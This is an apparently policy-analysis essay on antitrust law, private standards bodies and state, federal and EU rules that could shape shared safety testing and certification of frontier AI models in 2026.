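AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, and the Trump administration has called the request "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). In September, FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

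The suspicion is reasonable because a slowdown could protect the leaders' position. But a company could consistently ask for both a legal duty to pause and permission to cooperate until Congress creates that duty.

Private plaintiffs can also sue the companies. Hetzscholdt's *The Buist lawsuit* (2026), a blog post credited to ChatGPT, describes a suit filed on 18 September against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged pact to slow development. The post is a weak source for the details, though it links to a legal newspaper's report of the case. According to the post, the suit's main weakness is the difficulty of showing that such a recent pact has already harmed consumers. The alleged pact concerns the pace of development, so the case would not necessarily settle whether developers may share a test.

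Several specialists think the law gives companies more room to cooperate on testing alone than the argument over an exemption implies. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) concluded that cooperation between AI developers could benefit consumers if the developers followed proper antitrust procedures. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, points to existing routes that offer different degrees of protection. One is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies how it would respond to a proposed venture. A consortium with a written testing plan would suit that procedure well.

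Official guidance would help too. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, then asked for comments on possible new ones in February 2026 (Department of Justice, *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment*). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked for clear protection for joint work on AI safety and security. The Mercatus Center wanted the agencies to presume that AI research ventures help competition if they are reasonably limited to activities such as research, testing and validation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) shows continuing debate among its contributors in mid-November over whether existing law was enough. But Felstead notes that new guidelines would not stop private suits.

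A narrower proposal is already before Congress. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bill in July to exempt AI developers that share information about threats. The exemption might cover some of the incident reports SAFA reportedly wants to standardise, but probably not its certificates.

### Who can bind a company that never joined

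A private body can hold its members to rules they have accepted, but it has no such power over anyone else. In Allied Tube, the Court refused to treat the fire association as a kind of legislature, because no government had given it official authority. Similarly, SAFA could publish a threshold for Meta's models but could not fine Meta for ignoring it.

Congress cannot simply hand that power to an industry. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the producers of most of the country's coal, together with miners' representatives, set working hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised scheme in which the industry proposed prices and a federal agency had the final say. FINRA has a similar arrangement with the SEC. In 2024, a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling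 one brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

This is why the White House looked for a federal supervisor. The SEC was an obvious candidate because it already oversees self-regulatory organisations, but Congress gave it that role in securities markets, and a model's skill with pathogens is not obviously a securities matter. Without a new law, the SEC would probably have struggled to make a developer submit a model. It would also have had to handle secrets of an unfamiliar kind. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an AI testing body would soon produce information that was itself a national security asset, which no FINRA examination has ever done.

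The power grid may be a better precedent than finance. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, a non-profit, writes technical standards for the grid. Once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them, American power companies must comply or face fines. An AI body built this way could use the industry's expertise, but it would need an act of Congress and an agency able to judge the tests.

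### Rules that could create demand

None of the laws and proposals below requires a frontier developer to hold a particular private certificate, but some could accommodate one more easily than others.

| Source of demand | Position in December 2026 | Who chooses the standard | Could a private certificate count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | The developer | As supporting evidence |
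| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The developer | As supporting evidence |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | The developer; an auditor checks compliance | Perhaps, if the certifier also qualified as an auditor |
| EU AI Act | In force, with some duties postponed | EU bodies, though a developer can propose another method | Only if the European Commission accepted it as adequate |
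| GAAIA | A discussion draft in June; not law | Licensed auditors judge what is adequate | Yes, if the certifier obtained a licence |
| Government purchasing | No general requirement for a frontier certificate | The agency | Yes |
| Insurance | Voluntary | The insurer | Yes |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that because the companies have much of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own practices and gives government bodies the means to check their claims. Developers must explain how they use national and international standards, but California does not choose one for them.

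SB 53 could still give a private standard legal force. A developer that breaks its own published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If Google wrote SAFA's thresholds into its framework, California could penalise it for ignoring them. Google could avoid this by revising the framework, but it would have to publish and explain the change.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). A shared scheme could save its members some work by designing one report that satisfies both states and can be filed within 72 hours.

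Illinois comes closer to creating a market for certifiers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. But Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* explains that the auditors assess whether a company follows its own framework. A developer that promised very little could therefore pass easily. An auditor of Anthropic would have no cyberattack threshold to check, because the company's policy doesn't include one.

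The Great American AI Act (GAAIA), from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would go further. Their draft would give CAISI, the government's testing centre, $100 million a year and have it license "independent verification organizations". Each frontier developer would have to hire one for regular audits. The auditors would judge whether the developer's precautions against catastrophic risks were adequate and recommend changes if they were not. The draft did not require developers to follow these recommendations, but an aide to Trahan told Transformer that the version they introduced would.

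In June, Transformer wrote that House Democrats would probably oppose the bill and that Republican leaders were sceptical. Congress does not appear to have passed it since, and the bill will lapse if it is still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The EU AI Act contains the most detailed rules on how a standard can count towards legal compliance. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. For now, developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, which asks them to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. Once European standards bodies publish a suitable "harmonised standard", a developer that meets it will be legally presumed to comply. A developer that uses neither must convince the European Commission that its own method is adequate, and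 the Commission would probably treat an American certificate as evidence of that.

In July 2026, the EU postponed a different set of duties, those for high-risk AI systems. They will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. These duties cover uses such as hiring, so the delay affects Appia's members more than it affects a virology test.

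### Buyers and insurers

A government can create demand by refusing to buy uncertified products. Since 1995, US federal agencies have had to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies where practical, and Congress found in 2004 that such standards had replaced thousands of the government's own. The government looks for qualities in these bodies that the 2004 Act also lists, including openness, balance and a right of appeal. Giving its rivals a real vote would therefore improve SAFA's chances of gaining both limited antitrust protection and federal customers.

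The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes third-party assessment in which developers do not pay the assessor. The Defense Department would appoint research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as assessors under the June executive order. These centres depend on government sponsors, who restrict their outside work. Federal agencies would make the final decision. The proposal is modelled on FedRAMP, which vets cloud services for federal use. If agencies chose this route, a certificate from an industry body might do little to help developers win federal contracts.

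Insurers can make a voluntary standard hard to avoid even when no law requires it. In Allied Tube, the Court noted that many insurers refused to cover buildings that did not meet the electrical code, and testing laboratories normally would not list products that fell short of it. Inspectors and distributors often refused to use such products.

A small discount would have much less effect on AI developers. An audit at the lowest level that Brundage and colleagues describe costs at least $300,000. A 10% discount for certification would pay for that audit only if the developer's premiums were at least $3 million a year. Refusing to cover uncertified models would be far more persuasive, but insurers that agreed together to refuse could also face a boycott claim.

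### One scheme or several

The Illinois audits could make developers more or less likely to accept a common standard. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI put the same thresholds in their frameworks before 2028, an auditor could check all three companies against them, and the results might also be useful in California and New York. If they kept their present frameworks, auditors would have to learn each company's definitions and develop separate tests for them. After a few years, developers and auditors would both have a reason to resist a common standard, because it would make some of that work useless.

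GAAIA could also unite the schemes or divide them, depending on who sets the criteria for an adequate safeguard. CAISI could require every licensed auditor to use the same criteria. If it let auditors set their own, they might each choose different ones, and developers would look for the most lenient. The draft would also block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. If that provision took effect in early 2027, it would probably override the first two years of Illinois audits, and the federal system would have to be ready to replace them.

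Europe is likely to remain separate for longer. Nguyen and colleagues expect allied governments to be reluctant to let an American body funded by industry set international standards, and propose reserving seats for them from the start. Without such seats, a developer might need an American certificate for its insurer and also have to meet a European standard for the Commission, even if both required the same tests. Appia's plan to reuse evidence would help, because the two authorities could accept the same test report without agreeing on a passing score.

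Purchasing rules could unite the schemes fastest. If a large agency accepted only one certificate, most developers that wanted its business would apply for it. But the agency might commit itself to a test that was obsolete within a year. It could instead specify what any acceptable certificate must state, such as the harness, the number of attempts, the auditor's level of access and an expiry date. Several certifiers could then compete, and buyers could still compare their results.
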